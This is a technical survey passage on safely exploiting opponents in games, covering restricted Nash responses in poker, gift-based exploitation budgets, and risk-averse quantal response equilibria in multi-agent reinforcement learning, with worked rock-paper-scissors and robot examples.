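### A player who favours rock

Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the value of the game is 0. Past rounds suggest that the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would then win half the rounds and lose a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 per round. But an opponent who notices can play scissors and win every round, so this strategy has an exploitability of 1.

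One compromise is to play the equilibrium strategy in 90% of rounds and paper in the other 10%. This divides both the gain and the exploitability by ten, to 0.025 and 0.1. The agent can do better by leaving rock at one third and moving 10 percentage points from scissors to paper. This doubles the gain to 0.05, because the agent plays the best move more often and the worst move less often. The exploitability is still 0.1. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the agent wins 33.3% of rounds with rock and loses 43.3% with paper, an average of −0.1. An opponent who always plays paper does equally well.

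| Rock / paper / scissors | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% / 40% / 30% | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 33.3% / 43.3% / 23.3% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 33.3% / 66.7% / 0% | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% (best response) | 0.25 | 1 |

The last step is a bad bargain. It adds half as much again to the gain but triples the exploitability.

### Learning to play safely

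Littman's 1994 paper on Markov games includes a learning rule, minimax Q-learning, for the safe end of this range. The agent stores a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o. The value of a state is what the agent can guarantee there by choosing its probabilities π well:

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o).

A standard method called linear programming finds these probabilities. The update is the one from Q-learning, with the target r + γV(s′).

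Suppose a robot has to get past a guard through one of two doors. The left door gives a reward of 10 and the right door 5, but the robot gets nothing if the guard is at the door it chooses. A robot that always uses the same door gets nothing if the guard stands there, while one that goes left with probability 1/3 averages 3.33 wherever the guard stands. If the move into this state has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9, the target for that move is −1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 2.

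Ordinary Q-learning instead averages over what the guard has done so far. If the guard has always stood on the left, it values the right door at 5 and sends the robot there every time, which fails as soon as the guard moves. Minimax Q-learning avoids this failure, but it also never takes advantage of a guard who always stays on the left. As long as the players keep trying every pair of actions, it learns the same values however well the opponent plays. These values converge, as those of Q(κ) do, because taking a maximum of minimums is also a non-expansion.

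### Brittle best responses in poker

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested best responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They measured results in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet. A player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they treated similar hands as identical, which reduced the number of states to 6.45 billion.

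For each of seven poker programs, researchers typically recorded five million hands, counted how often the program took each action in each situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies. Each response then played against all seven programs and an eighth whose strategy was close to equilibrium.

| Program modelled | Best response against it | Near-equilibrium program against it | Best response's average against all eight |
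|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 36 | −129 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 123 | −14 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 93 | −142 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 41 | −148 |
| S1239 | 106 | 70 | 3 |
| S1399 | 118 | 68 | −11 |
| S2298 | 33 | 17 | 2 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 and lost to none of the seven. Every best response won more from its target than the near-equilibrium program did, but most of them lost money overall. A60 is a very weak program, yet every best response designed for another program lost to it. Even small errors in a model were costly. S1239 and S1399 were produced by the same method and differ only in how long it ran, but the response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the response designed for S1239.

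### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues consider a designer who has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the same way. They build this expectation into a modified game. At the start of each hand, a random draw forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p. Otherwise the opponent may play anything. The agent doesn't see the result of the draw. Its equilibrium strategy in this game is called the restricted Nash response. When p is 0, this is the ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

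Against the rock player, when p = 0.75, the agent plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Its expected payoff is 0.167 when the opponent follows the model and −0.333 when it doesn't, for a weighted average of 0.042. If p is below two thirds, the free opponent can play enough paper and scissors to cancel the bias towards rock, so the agent stays with the equilibrium strategy. Above 8/9, it always plays paper. The strategy with an exploitability of 0.1 is a solution only when p is exactly two thirds. In poker, the strategy changes in much smaller steps as p increases.

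This works only if the free opponent is an adversary. If it were an ordinary equilibrium player, rock would remain the most common move at any p above zero, so the best response would still be to play paper every time. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, explain that the free opponent knows the agent is trying to exploit the model, so its strategy generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game.

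McCracken and Bowling proposed in 2004 that an agent should choose the strategy that earns the most against its model of the opponent, among those with an exploitability of at most ε, but their method was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response with p above 0 is such a strategy for some ε. A program can find a restricted Nash response by solving one modified game, which took less than a day for their version of hold'em.

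When they varied p against models of PsOpti4 and A80, giving up a little gain removed most of the exploitability, which was several thousand millibets for the full best responses. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) found the same pattern in Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with 288 decision points. Against an opponent who called too often, p = 0.5 gave 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability.

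Mixing in a best response works so badly because, when the opponent is close to equilibrium, many actions earn nearly the same against it, and a best response always picks whichever earns slightly more. If a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the best response is to always play paper, which gains 0.01 but has an exploitability of 1. In Leduc, the most exploitable strategy that Li and Huang plotted, which could lose 3.01 chips per hand, was the best response to the mildest opponent.

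Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, consider guarding against the adversary in the modified game excessively conservative for an agent that is fairly confident in its model. They would prefer to protect against opponents close to the model. They show that a best response to the model loses less than MNδ if each of the opponent's N options has a probability within δ of the model's and no payoff exceeds M. In rock-paper-scissors, errors of up to 0.05 lead to a loss of less than 0.15. But N is the number of complete strategies, which is enormous in poker, so the bound offers little protection there. The 30% shortfall against S1239 also suggests that the opponent has to be very close to the model for a best response to work well.

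### Models with gaps

A restricted Nash response is the best trade-off only if the model is right, and a model built from observations has errors and gaps. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this on a program resembling Orange, an overly aggressive player that a perfect response could beat by 28 millibets per hand. As p rose, the responses earned more against the model but, beyond a point, less against the actual program. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the agent easier to exploit and reduced its earnings.

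The source of the observations also mattered. Hands that the opponent program had played against itself showed how it normally plays, but they were useless because it avoided some situations altogether. In those situations, the model assumed by default that the opponent would call every bet, so the response was built to profit from calls that the real opponent would not have made. Hands against a simple program that never folds and calls or raises at random gave a much better model, because they took the opponent into more situations.

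Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate p for each decision point and raises it with the number of observations. A designer might set p to 0 where there are no observations and increase it to 0.9 by the tenth. Where nobody has seen the opponent act, it is free to take any action, so the agent prepares for all of them. Johanson and Bowling report good trade-offs even with very little data.

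### Games too large to solve

All these methods solve the whole game, or a simplified version of it, in advance. In larger games, a program has to search a few moves ahead from the current position and estimate what comes after. Milec and colleagues note that earlier programs of this kind assumed perfect play beyond the search limit, even when they had a model of the opponent's mistakes, so they missed any mistake that came later.

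A method called Adapting Beyond Depth-limit (ABD) gives each player a small portfolio of complete strategies. At the search limit, each player picks one for the rest of the game. Where the opponent must follow the model, the model also determines the opponent's play after the limit. The program estimates the payoff of each combination of strategies by playing out a sample of games, then solves the resulting small game.

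One test used Battleships on a 2×2 board against an opponent that always fires at the top-left corner last, so the best response is to put the ship there. When the search covered one or two of the opponent's moves, ABD earned 1, while the older method earned 0.25, no more than the value of the game. ABD also found the safe corner in a 5×5 version with more than 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of play. In Leduc, ABD earned 4.2 against one opponent with late mistakes, while the older method earned 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, ABD earned only slightly more than the older method, 2.54 to 2.48.

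The evidence for safety in large games is weaker. ABD provably gives a restricted Nash response if the portfolio contains every strategy worth considering, but even a mid-sized version of Battleships would need about 10²⁵ strategies. In Leduc, where the portfolio had only two strategies, ABD could not find an unexploitable strategy even at its most cautious setting. The 5×5 test only checked whether ABD found the best response to a known opponent.

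### Learning the opponent's habits during play

Often the agent has no model of the opponent beforehand and has to learn during the game. Under the simplest rule, fictitious play, the agent counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. Ganzfried and Sun point out that a Bayesian agent does the same if it begins with a standard kind of prior belief, equivalent to having seen a few imaginary moves. Counting is harder in poker, because an agent that never sees the opponent's cards doesn't know which situation the opponent acted in.

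Ganzfried and Sun also prove that a strategy's average payoff against an opponent whose strategy is uncertain equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, so uncertainty about the opponent doesn't make a Bayesian agent careful. Suppose one agent playing rock-paper-scissors is certain that its opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Another believes that its opponent plays the same move every round, with a 50% chance that the move is rock and a 25% chance for each of the others. Both beliefs give the same average strategy, so both agents choose paper in the next round.

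Fictitious play is also predictable. An opponent who knows the rule can work out the agent's next move and beat it in every round. Fudenberg and Levine's cautious fictitious play (1995) makes the choice random, with

P(a) proportional to e^(u(a)/λ),

where u(a) is what action a would have earned on average against the opponent's past moves and λ sets the amount of randomness. If the opponent has played rock half the time and the others a quarter each, u is 0.25 for paper, 0 for rock and −0.25 for scissors. With λ = 0.1 the agent plays paper 92% of the time. With λ = 0.5 it plays paper 51%, rock 31% and scissors 19% of the time, which gains 0.08 and has an exploitability of 0.20.

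Fudenberg and Levine proved that, against any opponent, this rule's average regret (its shortfall against the best fixed action) falls in the long run to a small number, which the designer can reduce by choosing a smaller λ. They called this property universal consistency. Regret matching has a similar guarantee.

In rock-paper-scissors, this guarantee provides both safety and profit. If the opponent keeps playing rock half the time, the agent's average approaches 0.25. If the opponent plays to hurt the agent as much as possible, the agent still averages almost 0, because for any sequence of opposing moves, some fixed move would have earned at least 0. But the guarantee needs many rounds to take effect, and an agent with a small λ remains easy to exploit in any single round.

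The comparison with a fixed action also does not account for patterns in the opponent's play. An opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors in order plays each move equally often, so no fixed move does better than break even. The agent meets the guarantee by breaking even, although a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

The guarantee is even less useful when the opponent reacts to the agent. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. The opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round but has a regret of 2 per round, because defecting would have earned 5 against the same moves. An agent that always defects earns about 1 per round and has no regret. The regret calculation treats the opponent's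 moves as fixed, although this opponent would have stopped cooperating after the agent's first defection. A learner with low regret therefore cannot keep cooperating with this opponent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report that researchers have proposed other measures of regret for adaptive opponents.

### Staking only what the opponent has given away

An agent may need a guarantee that holds over a limited number of rounds. As Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, recount, Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent beyond equilibrium play without risking the value of the game. In 2015 they disproved their own conjecture. Their agent keeps an account, k, which starts at 0. After each round it applies

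k ← k + u(σ, o) − v,

where u(σ, o) is the average payoff of its strategy σ against the move o that the opponent made, and v is the value of the game. In each round, the agent may play only a strategy with an exploitability of at most k. The account therefore never falls below zero, so the agent's expected total is never less than it could have secured by equilibrium play.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this agent never deviates from equilibrium, because the equilibrium strategy always averages 0 and so adds nothing to the account. The agent can deviate only after the opponent makes a gift, Ganzfried and Sandholm's term for a move that loses against the equilibrium strategy. Suppose the opponent sometimes misses its turn and forfeits the round. The first forfeit adds 1 to the account, enough for the agent to play paper with certainty in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock,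 the account rises to 2. If it plays scissors, the account returns to 0 and the agent goes back to equilibrium play.

Gifts are common in richer games. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011) note in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* that even experienced human players often choose actions they should never choose. When the opponent's strategy is partly hidden, the agent has to estimate the size of a gift conservatively, by assuming that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation the agent did not observe.

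One version of the method waits until the account can cover a full best response, while another risks whatever the account contains in each round. McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule also adds a small allowance each round, such as 1/t in round t, which lets the agent experiment even in rock-paper-scissors. Over 1,000 rounds these allowances add up to about 7.5, an average of less than 0.01 per round. The rule is fully safe only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

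Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case payoff of whatever approximate equilibrium strategy the agent has. This makes the method usable, but the guarantee is only as good as that strategy. The change also makes gifts easier to obtain. If the strategy could lose 0.1 per round, an opponent who merely fails to find its weakness gives the agent a gift without making any mistake, and the agent may then risk and lose that amount.

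### Waiting for evidence

Li and Huang's method, from July 2026, combines a restricted response with a statistical test and a check on the finished strategy. The agent starts with the equilibrium strategy. It sorts similar situations into groups (12 in Leduc) and calculates an interval for how often the opponent takes each action in each group. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them. An action counts as a mistake only when its whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%, provided the opponent's strategy stays fixed and some idealised sampling conditions hold.

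The agent then assumes the smallest mistake consistent with the data. If the equilibrium strategy raises 10% of the time and the interval for the opponent runs from 25% to 35%, the model has the opponent raising 25% of the time. The agent computes restricted responses at several values of p. Before playing a response, it calculates the response's exact exploitability in the original game and rejects the response if that exceeds a limit set by the designer. This check doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the gain but cannot take the exploitability over the limit.

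The experiment compared several rules against 24 opponents, over 800 hands per opponent and with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the others deviated a little everywhere. The gains are averages over the last fifth of the hands.

| Rule | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 |
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
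| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, p limited by the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The mixture earned slightly more than the budgeted agent, but it could lose almost 14 times as much. On a subset of six opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 gained 0.235 with an exploitability of 0.248, while a budget of 0.30 gained 0.234 with an exploitability of 0.254. Adjusting p during the match did not produce a better trade-off on these opponents, but it lets the designer set a limit in advance instead of relying on one that happens to hold for a particular p.

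A budget also gives a weaker guarantee than staking only gifts. With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, an agent can lose 120 chips in expectation over 800 hands, whereas an agent that stakes only its gifts at worst breaks even in expectation. In longer matches, the budgeted agent lost about 0.002 chips per hand to two of the opponents.

The agent captured only 18% of the available gain, mainly because it had to wait for evidence. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about 1,000 observations in that group, and 800 hands provide only tens. In a separate test with the 12 opponents who deviated a little everywhere, the agent acted against one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. Large mistakes can be just as hard to confirm if they are rare. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.30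 chips per hand to a best response, but the situation was so rare that the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

The exploitability check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the strategy. But it has to go through every possible course of play, which rules it out for full-scale hold'em.

### Opponents who feign weakness

Ganzfried and Sun list several reasons why a model of the opponent built during play can be wrong. The opponent may have been lucky or unlucky with its cards, may be improving, or may be playing badly on purpose to punish the agent's response.

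Suppose the rock player tries such a trick. It plays as modelled for 400 rounds and loses 100 points to an agent that always plays paper. It then switches to scissors, wins everything back in 100 rounds, and continues to profit for as long as the agent keeps using its old model. Against the restricted response that plays rock a third of the time, it loses only 67 points during the first stage but needs 200 rounds to recover them. An agent that kept counting moves, as in fictitious play, would switch to rock after 50 rounds of scissors and keep half its winnings. This agent would still need some randomness, because an opponent this clever could also predict the switch.

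In poker, the opponent can make deliberate mistakes in small pots and profit in large ones, so counting rounds understates the danger. Tracking the total value of the opponent's gifts avoids this problem. The opponent can then win back what it gave away, but on average no more than that.

Li and Huang tested their agent against an opponent that deviated strongly from equilibrium, then switched to a best response against the agent once it had responded. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. Without the budget, it lost an average of 1.25 per hand and as much as 3.24 on a single hand. They also tried an opponent that computed a new best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. The agent's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063, exactly the exploitability it had calculated for the strategy it was playing. Only the budget limited losses here, because the statistical test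 assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed.

### When the players' interests are not opposed

These guarantees require a two-player zero-sum game. Ponsen and colleagues explain that equilibrium strategies in such games are interchangeable. If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the result is still an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one the opponent has in mind. This is not true of games in general. In Chicken, two drivers approach a one-lane bridge, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. There is an equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and another in which they do the reverse. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go straight and get −10.

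An agent can still compute its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. In Chicken this is to always swerve, which guarantees at least −1. But maximin is designed for an opponent who would accept any loss to harm the agent. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a compromise in which the opponent minimises the agent's payoff with probability ε and otherwise maximises its own. The agent plays a best response to this mixture. A model of the opponent, if available, can replace the hostile part, which extends the restricted Nash response to games that are not zero-sum.

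Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists for any number of players, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. His exact program took about 4 seconds on average for two players with 25 options each, but almost 8 minutes for three players with five options each.

In one of his examples, a guard can protect one of three targets against an attacker. If ε is below 0.314, the guard can use its Nash equilibrium strategy, with which it could lose 3.06 against a hostile attacker. For ε between 0.314 and 0.569, it can use an intermediate strategy, with which it could lose 1.77. For higher values it should use its maximin strategy, with which it could lose 0.96. But the guard also expects to lose 0.96 in the Nash equilibrium and in the intermediate case, so in this game it gains nothing by risking more than the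 maximin loss.

In Chicken, such caution can lower the agent's payoff. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each swerves 90% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1. A hostile opponent always goes straight. As long as ε is below 10%, a rational opponent can go straight less often to compensate, so the overall probability of facing an opponent who goes straight stays at 10% and the agent can keep swerving 90% of the time. If ε is above 10%, going straight is too dangerous and the agent always swerves. A rational opponent who knows this then always goes straight, and the agent's payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.

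## Finding stable strategies when every player is cautious

In the game of Chicken, one driver's caution changes what the other driver should do. When all players allow for each other's errors, an outcome is stable only if each player's strategy is the best response to the others' cautious strategies. Game theorists have defined several equilibria of this kind, which differ in how large the errors can be and what determines those errors.

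### Rare mistakes

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed the trembling-hand equilibrium, in which each player allows for small mistakes by the others. He considered restricted games in which every player must choose every action with at least some tiny probability, as if a hand might slip. A set of strategies is a trembling-hand equilibrium if equilibria of these restricted games approach it as the minimum probabilities shrink towards zero. Every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one.

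Suppose two warehouse robots decide separately whether to join a job that needs both of them or to work alone. Working alone earns 6. Joining earns 6 if the other robot joins too, and nothing otherwise. Both joining is a Nash equilibrium, because neither robot gains by switching. But if the other robot fails to join 1% of the time, joining earns only 5.94. Any chance of a mistake makes working alone better, so the only trembling-hand equilibrium is for both to work alone.

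If the joint job is worth 10 instead, joining is better whenever the other robot joins more than 60% of the time. Both robots joining and both working alone are then trembling-hand equilibria. The method therefore rules out only equilibria that even the rarest mistakes would upset. It doesn't specify how often mistakes happen, and it allows a ruinous mistake to be as likely as a harmless one.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

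Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. In a QRE, better actions are more likely but never certain. The usual version uses the formula of cautious fictitious play,

P(a) proportional to e^(u(a)/ε),

but u(a) is now the action's average payoff against the others' current strategies instead of the opponent's past moves, and ε replaces λ as the amount of smoothing. In a QRE, every player's probabilities must fit the other players' probabilities at the same time.

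In the version of the joint job that pays 10, with ε = 1, there is a QRE in which each robot joins 97.8% of the time. Joining then earns an average of 9.78, which is 3.78 more than working alone. Since e^3.78 is about 44, joining is about 44 times as likely as working alone, which gives 97.8% again. There are two other equilibria, in which each robot joins 67% or 0.25% of the time. With ε = 3, the only equilibrium is one in which each robot joins 22% of the time.

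Enough smoothing therefore leaves a single equilibrium, but the amount needed depends on the size of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times as large, ε = 3 would have the effect that ε = 0.3 has now, and there would be three equilibria again. This is a problem in a Markov game because the payoffs at each step include the value of later steps, which the agents still have to learn.

### Adding an imagined adversary

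Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, combined smoothing with risk aversion. Each player i chooses its strategy π_i to maximise

min over p of {E[payoff of π_i against p] + D(p, π_−i)/τ_i} − ε_i ν(π_i).

Here π_−i stands for the other players' actual strategies, and p is the strategy an imagined adversary puts in their place. D measures how far p is from π_−i, so the adversary faces a larger penalty for a larger change. The penalty falls as τ_i rises, which makes the player more cautious. The last term smooths the player's choices, because ν is lowest when all actions are equally likely. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of strategies in which no player can improve this adjusted objective by changing only their own strategy.

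For D, Mazumdar and colleagues mainly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/π), which turns the first part of the objective into entropic risk, with τ as the level of caution. Suppose a robot with τ = 0.5 considers joining when the other robot joins 95% of the time, so that the average payoff is 9.5. The adversary lowers the other robot's chance of joining to 11%, which reduces the average payoff to 1.1 but adds a penalty of 4.6. Joining is therefore worth about 5.75 to the cautious robot, slightly less than the 6 it gets by working alone.

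Players in this model are averse only to randomness that comes from others. If they were also averse to the randomness of their own strategies, an equilibrium might not exist, as Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2010. With this restriction, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium, with or without smoothing.

### Why this equilibrium can be computed

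No efficient method is known for finding Nash equilibria, even in two-player games, unless the game has special structure such as being zero-sum. The problem is among the hardest in a complexity class called PPAD. No-regret learning finds coarse correlated equilibria, but a game can have many of these. Some require the players to coordinate, and some include actions that are worse than an alternative no matter what the other players do.

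Risk aversion alone does not solve the problem. It can even make a zero-sum game harder, because two players who adjust their payoffs for risk may both prefer the same change. The solution is to treat each imagined adversary as a separate player, which turns a two-player game into a four-player one. Each adversary loses whatever its player gains from the payoff table, so the payoffs cancel when all four objectives are added, even if the two player–adversary pairs are weighted differently. Only the smoothing terms and the adversaries' penalties remain, and these do not depend on the game.

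When all four players learn with low regret, their play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of the larger game. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that if the smoothing is strong enough to outweigh the adversaries' penalties, the players' average strategies form a Nash equilibrium, as in a zero-sum game. The two original players' average strategies are then an RQE of the original game.

The general condition for two players is

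ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂,

where ξ₁ is the smallest multiple of player 2's smoothing term that, when subtracted from player 1's price term, makes the result concave in player 2's strategy, and ξ₂ is defined in the same way with the players exchanged. D must also be convex in both strategies together. If D is the KL divergence and ν is the log-barrier, −Σ ln π(a), then each ξ is 1/τ and the condition becomes

ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ ≥ 1.

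The same condition applies to the smoothing in the usual QRE formula if D is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. A high ετ for one player can offset a low ετ for the other, for example 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With more players the condition is stricter, because each player's ε must be at least the sum of the corresponding ξ terms from all the other players.

Scaling all the payoffs does not change the effect of the product of ε and τ. If the payoffs become ten times as large, the same ε smooths a tenth as much relative to them, but the same τ makes the player ten times as risk-averse.

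In the joint job, log-barrier smoothing with ε = 0.2 and no risk aversion leaves three equilibria, in which each robot joins 95%, 62% or 3.4% of the time. The condition requires τ = 5 for both robots, which leaves only one equilibrium, in which each joins 3.3% of the time. A τ of about 0.11 would be enough in this game, but the condition is much stricter because it has to work for every possible payoff table.

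### Two agents on a cliff

The condition is useful in Markov games because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. In a game with a fixed number of steps, a program can work backwards from the end. At each step it treats the Q-values in each state as a table of payoffs, finds an RQE, and uses the result to value the previous step. The designer can check the condition once, without knowing any of these tables. The players can also be risk-averse about the transitions.

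If the transitions are unknown, Mazumdar and colleagues estimate them with a simulator. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples for each combination of a state and the players' actions. But each added player multiplies the number of combinations, so ten players with four actions each have about a million joint actions in every state.

Mazumdar and colleagues tested the method on a 6×6 cliff grid with two agents. Falling gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 1, and other steps give 0. Agents move in the intended direction 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when they are within one cell of each other, so each agent makes the other's route more dangerous. They show the resulting routes for two settings of τ and ε, both of which meet the condition. In the first, one agent takes a longer route away from the cliff, while the other avoids both the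 cliff and the first agent's path but never reaches its goal. In the second, both agents reach their goals by riskier routes, and one waits in a corner until the other has passed.

The experiment shows that the parameters change how the agents respond to each other as well as to the cliff. But Mazumdar and colleagues report no returns, so we can't tell whether either pair did better than ordinary learners. An agent that never reaches its goal is clearly too cautious.

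### Games without a final step

Working backwards is impossible in a game with no last step. In such games, players usually discount later rewards and use stationary strategies, which depend on the state but not on the time. For general Markov games, even coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute when strategies must be stationary.

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) adapts Q-learning to two players in this setting. The update replaces the value of the best next action with the RQE value of the next state. The proof requires the four-player game to be strongly monotone. Roughly, this means that the further the players move from equilibrium, the more steeply the slopes of their objectives point back towards it. The RQE is then unique, and a small change in the payoffs changes it only a little.

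For the Q-values to converge, the discount factor must also satisfy

γ ≤ α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂)),

where α measures how strongly monotone the game is, L limits how fast D can change, and A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions. With two actions each and α = L = 1, γ can be at most 0.15, so a reward two steps away counts for about 2%. For γ = 0.99, α would have to be about 560 times L.

The proof also requires D to be a metric, which means that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). But a strongly monotone game needs a D that curves upwards as the adversary moves away. With such a D, the distance from either of two strategies to their midpoint is less than half the distance between them, so a detour through the midpoint is shorter than the direct route, which violates the triangle inequality. At best, the proof works for an asymmetric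 D that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out the KL divergence. The 2025 paper has no experiments.

A year later, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, covered the KL divergence with log-barrier smoothing. They also weakened the condition for a unique RQE to

16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1.

For two identical players, ετ only has to exceed 1/4, whereas the original condition required 1. In the joint job with ε = 0.2, this lowers the required τ from 5 to just above 1.25.

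The new algorithm has an actor, which adjusts the strategies, and a critic, which estimates the Q-values. The actor takes much larger steps than the critic, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so the strategies stay close to the equilibrium of the current Q-values while those values slowly improve. The proof shows that the strategies themselves approach the RQE, not only their averages. But the proof still requires a discount factor below some threshold and a learner that keeps visiting every state and trying every action. The algorithm also needs access to the opponent's strategy, and Zhang and Mazumdar leave a version without this requirement to future work.

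The approach was tested on three tasks. In a game between an inspector and someone who may break the rules, gradient learning without risk aversion or smoothing never settled. With ε = 0.2, learning settled faster as τ increased. The inspector inspected less often, and the other player complied more often.

In a grid world where two agents could cooperate or exploit each other, ten risk-averse training runs gave similar results, while ten risk-neutral runs differed widely and some may never have converged. In a game of tag, two pursuers with a shared reward chased an agent whose policy was fixed. Over five runs, the risk-averse pursuers averaged a reward of 36.7 with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two widely used multi-agent methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, averaged 35.5 and 30.2, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 9.5. The lead over MAPPO is small compared with the variation between runs, so the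 results are better evidence of steadier training than of higher rewards. Some settings did not meet the theory's condition, and the neural-network version has no convergence guarantee. The benefit therefore seems to extend to cases the proofs don't cover, but the experiments don't test the proofs.

All these guarantees assume a separate entry for every state. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe each state and joint action by d features instead, and estimate Q-values as weighted sums of these. Their algorithm works on episodes of H steps and explores by overestimating the value of what it has not yet tried. After K episodes, the main part of its regret grows as

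B√(K d³ H³),

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the risk measure. B is the range of possible values, and it widens as the smoothing increases. The bound depends on the number of features but not on the number of states, which may be infinite. A further term grows in proportion to K if the program solves for the equilibrium or the risk adjustment only approximately, so these errors limit how low the average regret can go.

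Gonzales and colleagues also prove that the strategies change gradually with the estimated payoffs, whereas Nash equilibria can change abruptly. In the joint job, both robots joining is a Nash equilibrium if the payoff for working alone is 9.9, but at 10.1 the only equilibrium is for both to work alone. An estimation error of 0.2 can therefore reverse what both robots do. Gonzales and colleagues report that, in coordination tasks, their agents earned rewards competitive with those of Nash-based methods when paired with their training partners, and behaved more robustly with partners from other training runs.

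### When each player may see a false state

These results assume that every player sees the true state. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. In its state-adversarial Markov game, several agents share one reward, and each agent has its own adversary, which can show it any observation from that agent's perturbation set in place of the true state. For example, if a team has to cover several landmarks, false observations can send the agents in the wrong directions and leave one landmark uncovered.

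Han and colleagues prove that a team, like a single agent, may have no strategy that is best in every state. They then look for a robust equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its return and no adversary can lower it, whatever the starting state. This may not exist either. Each state has an equilibrium on its own, but an agent has to respond in the same way to the same observation, even when it comes from different states that call for different actions.

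Han and colleagues therefore use a weaker goal. The designer assigns a probability to each starting state, and the team maximises the average of its worst-case returns over those states, weighted by those probabilities. They prove that a strategy achieving this maximum exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

In the ring of three states from the single-agent case, the best memoryless policy depends on where the agent starts. If all three starting states are equally likely, the best policy is to stay every time, for an average of 66.7. If the agent always starts in state 1, where that policy earns nothing, the best one stays about 90% of the time. Once the designer specifies how likely each starting state is, there is a best policy, but it may do badly from a state the designer considered unlikely.

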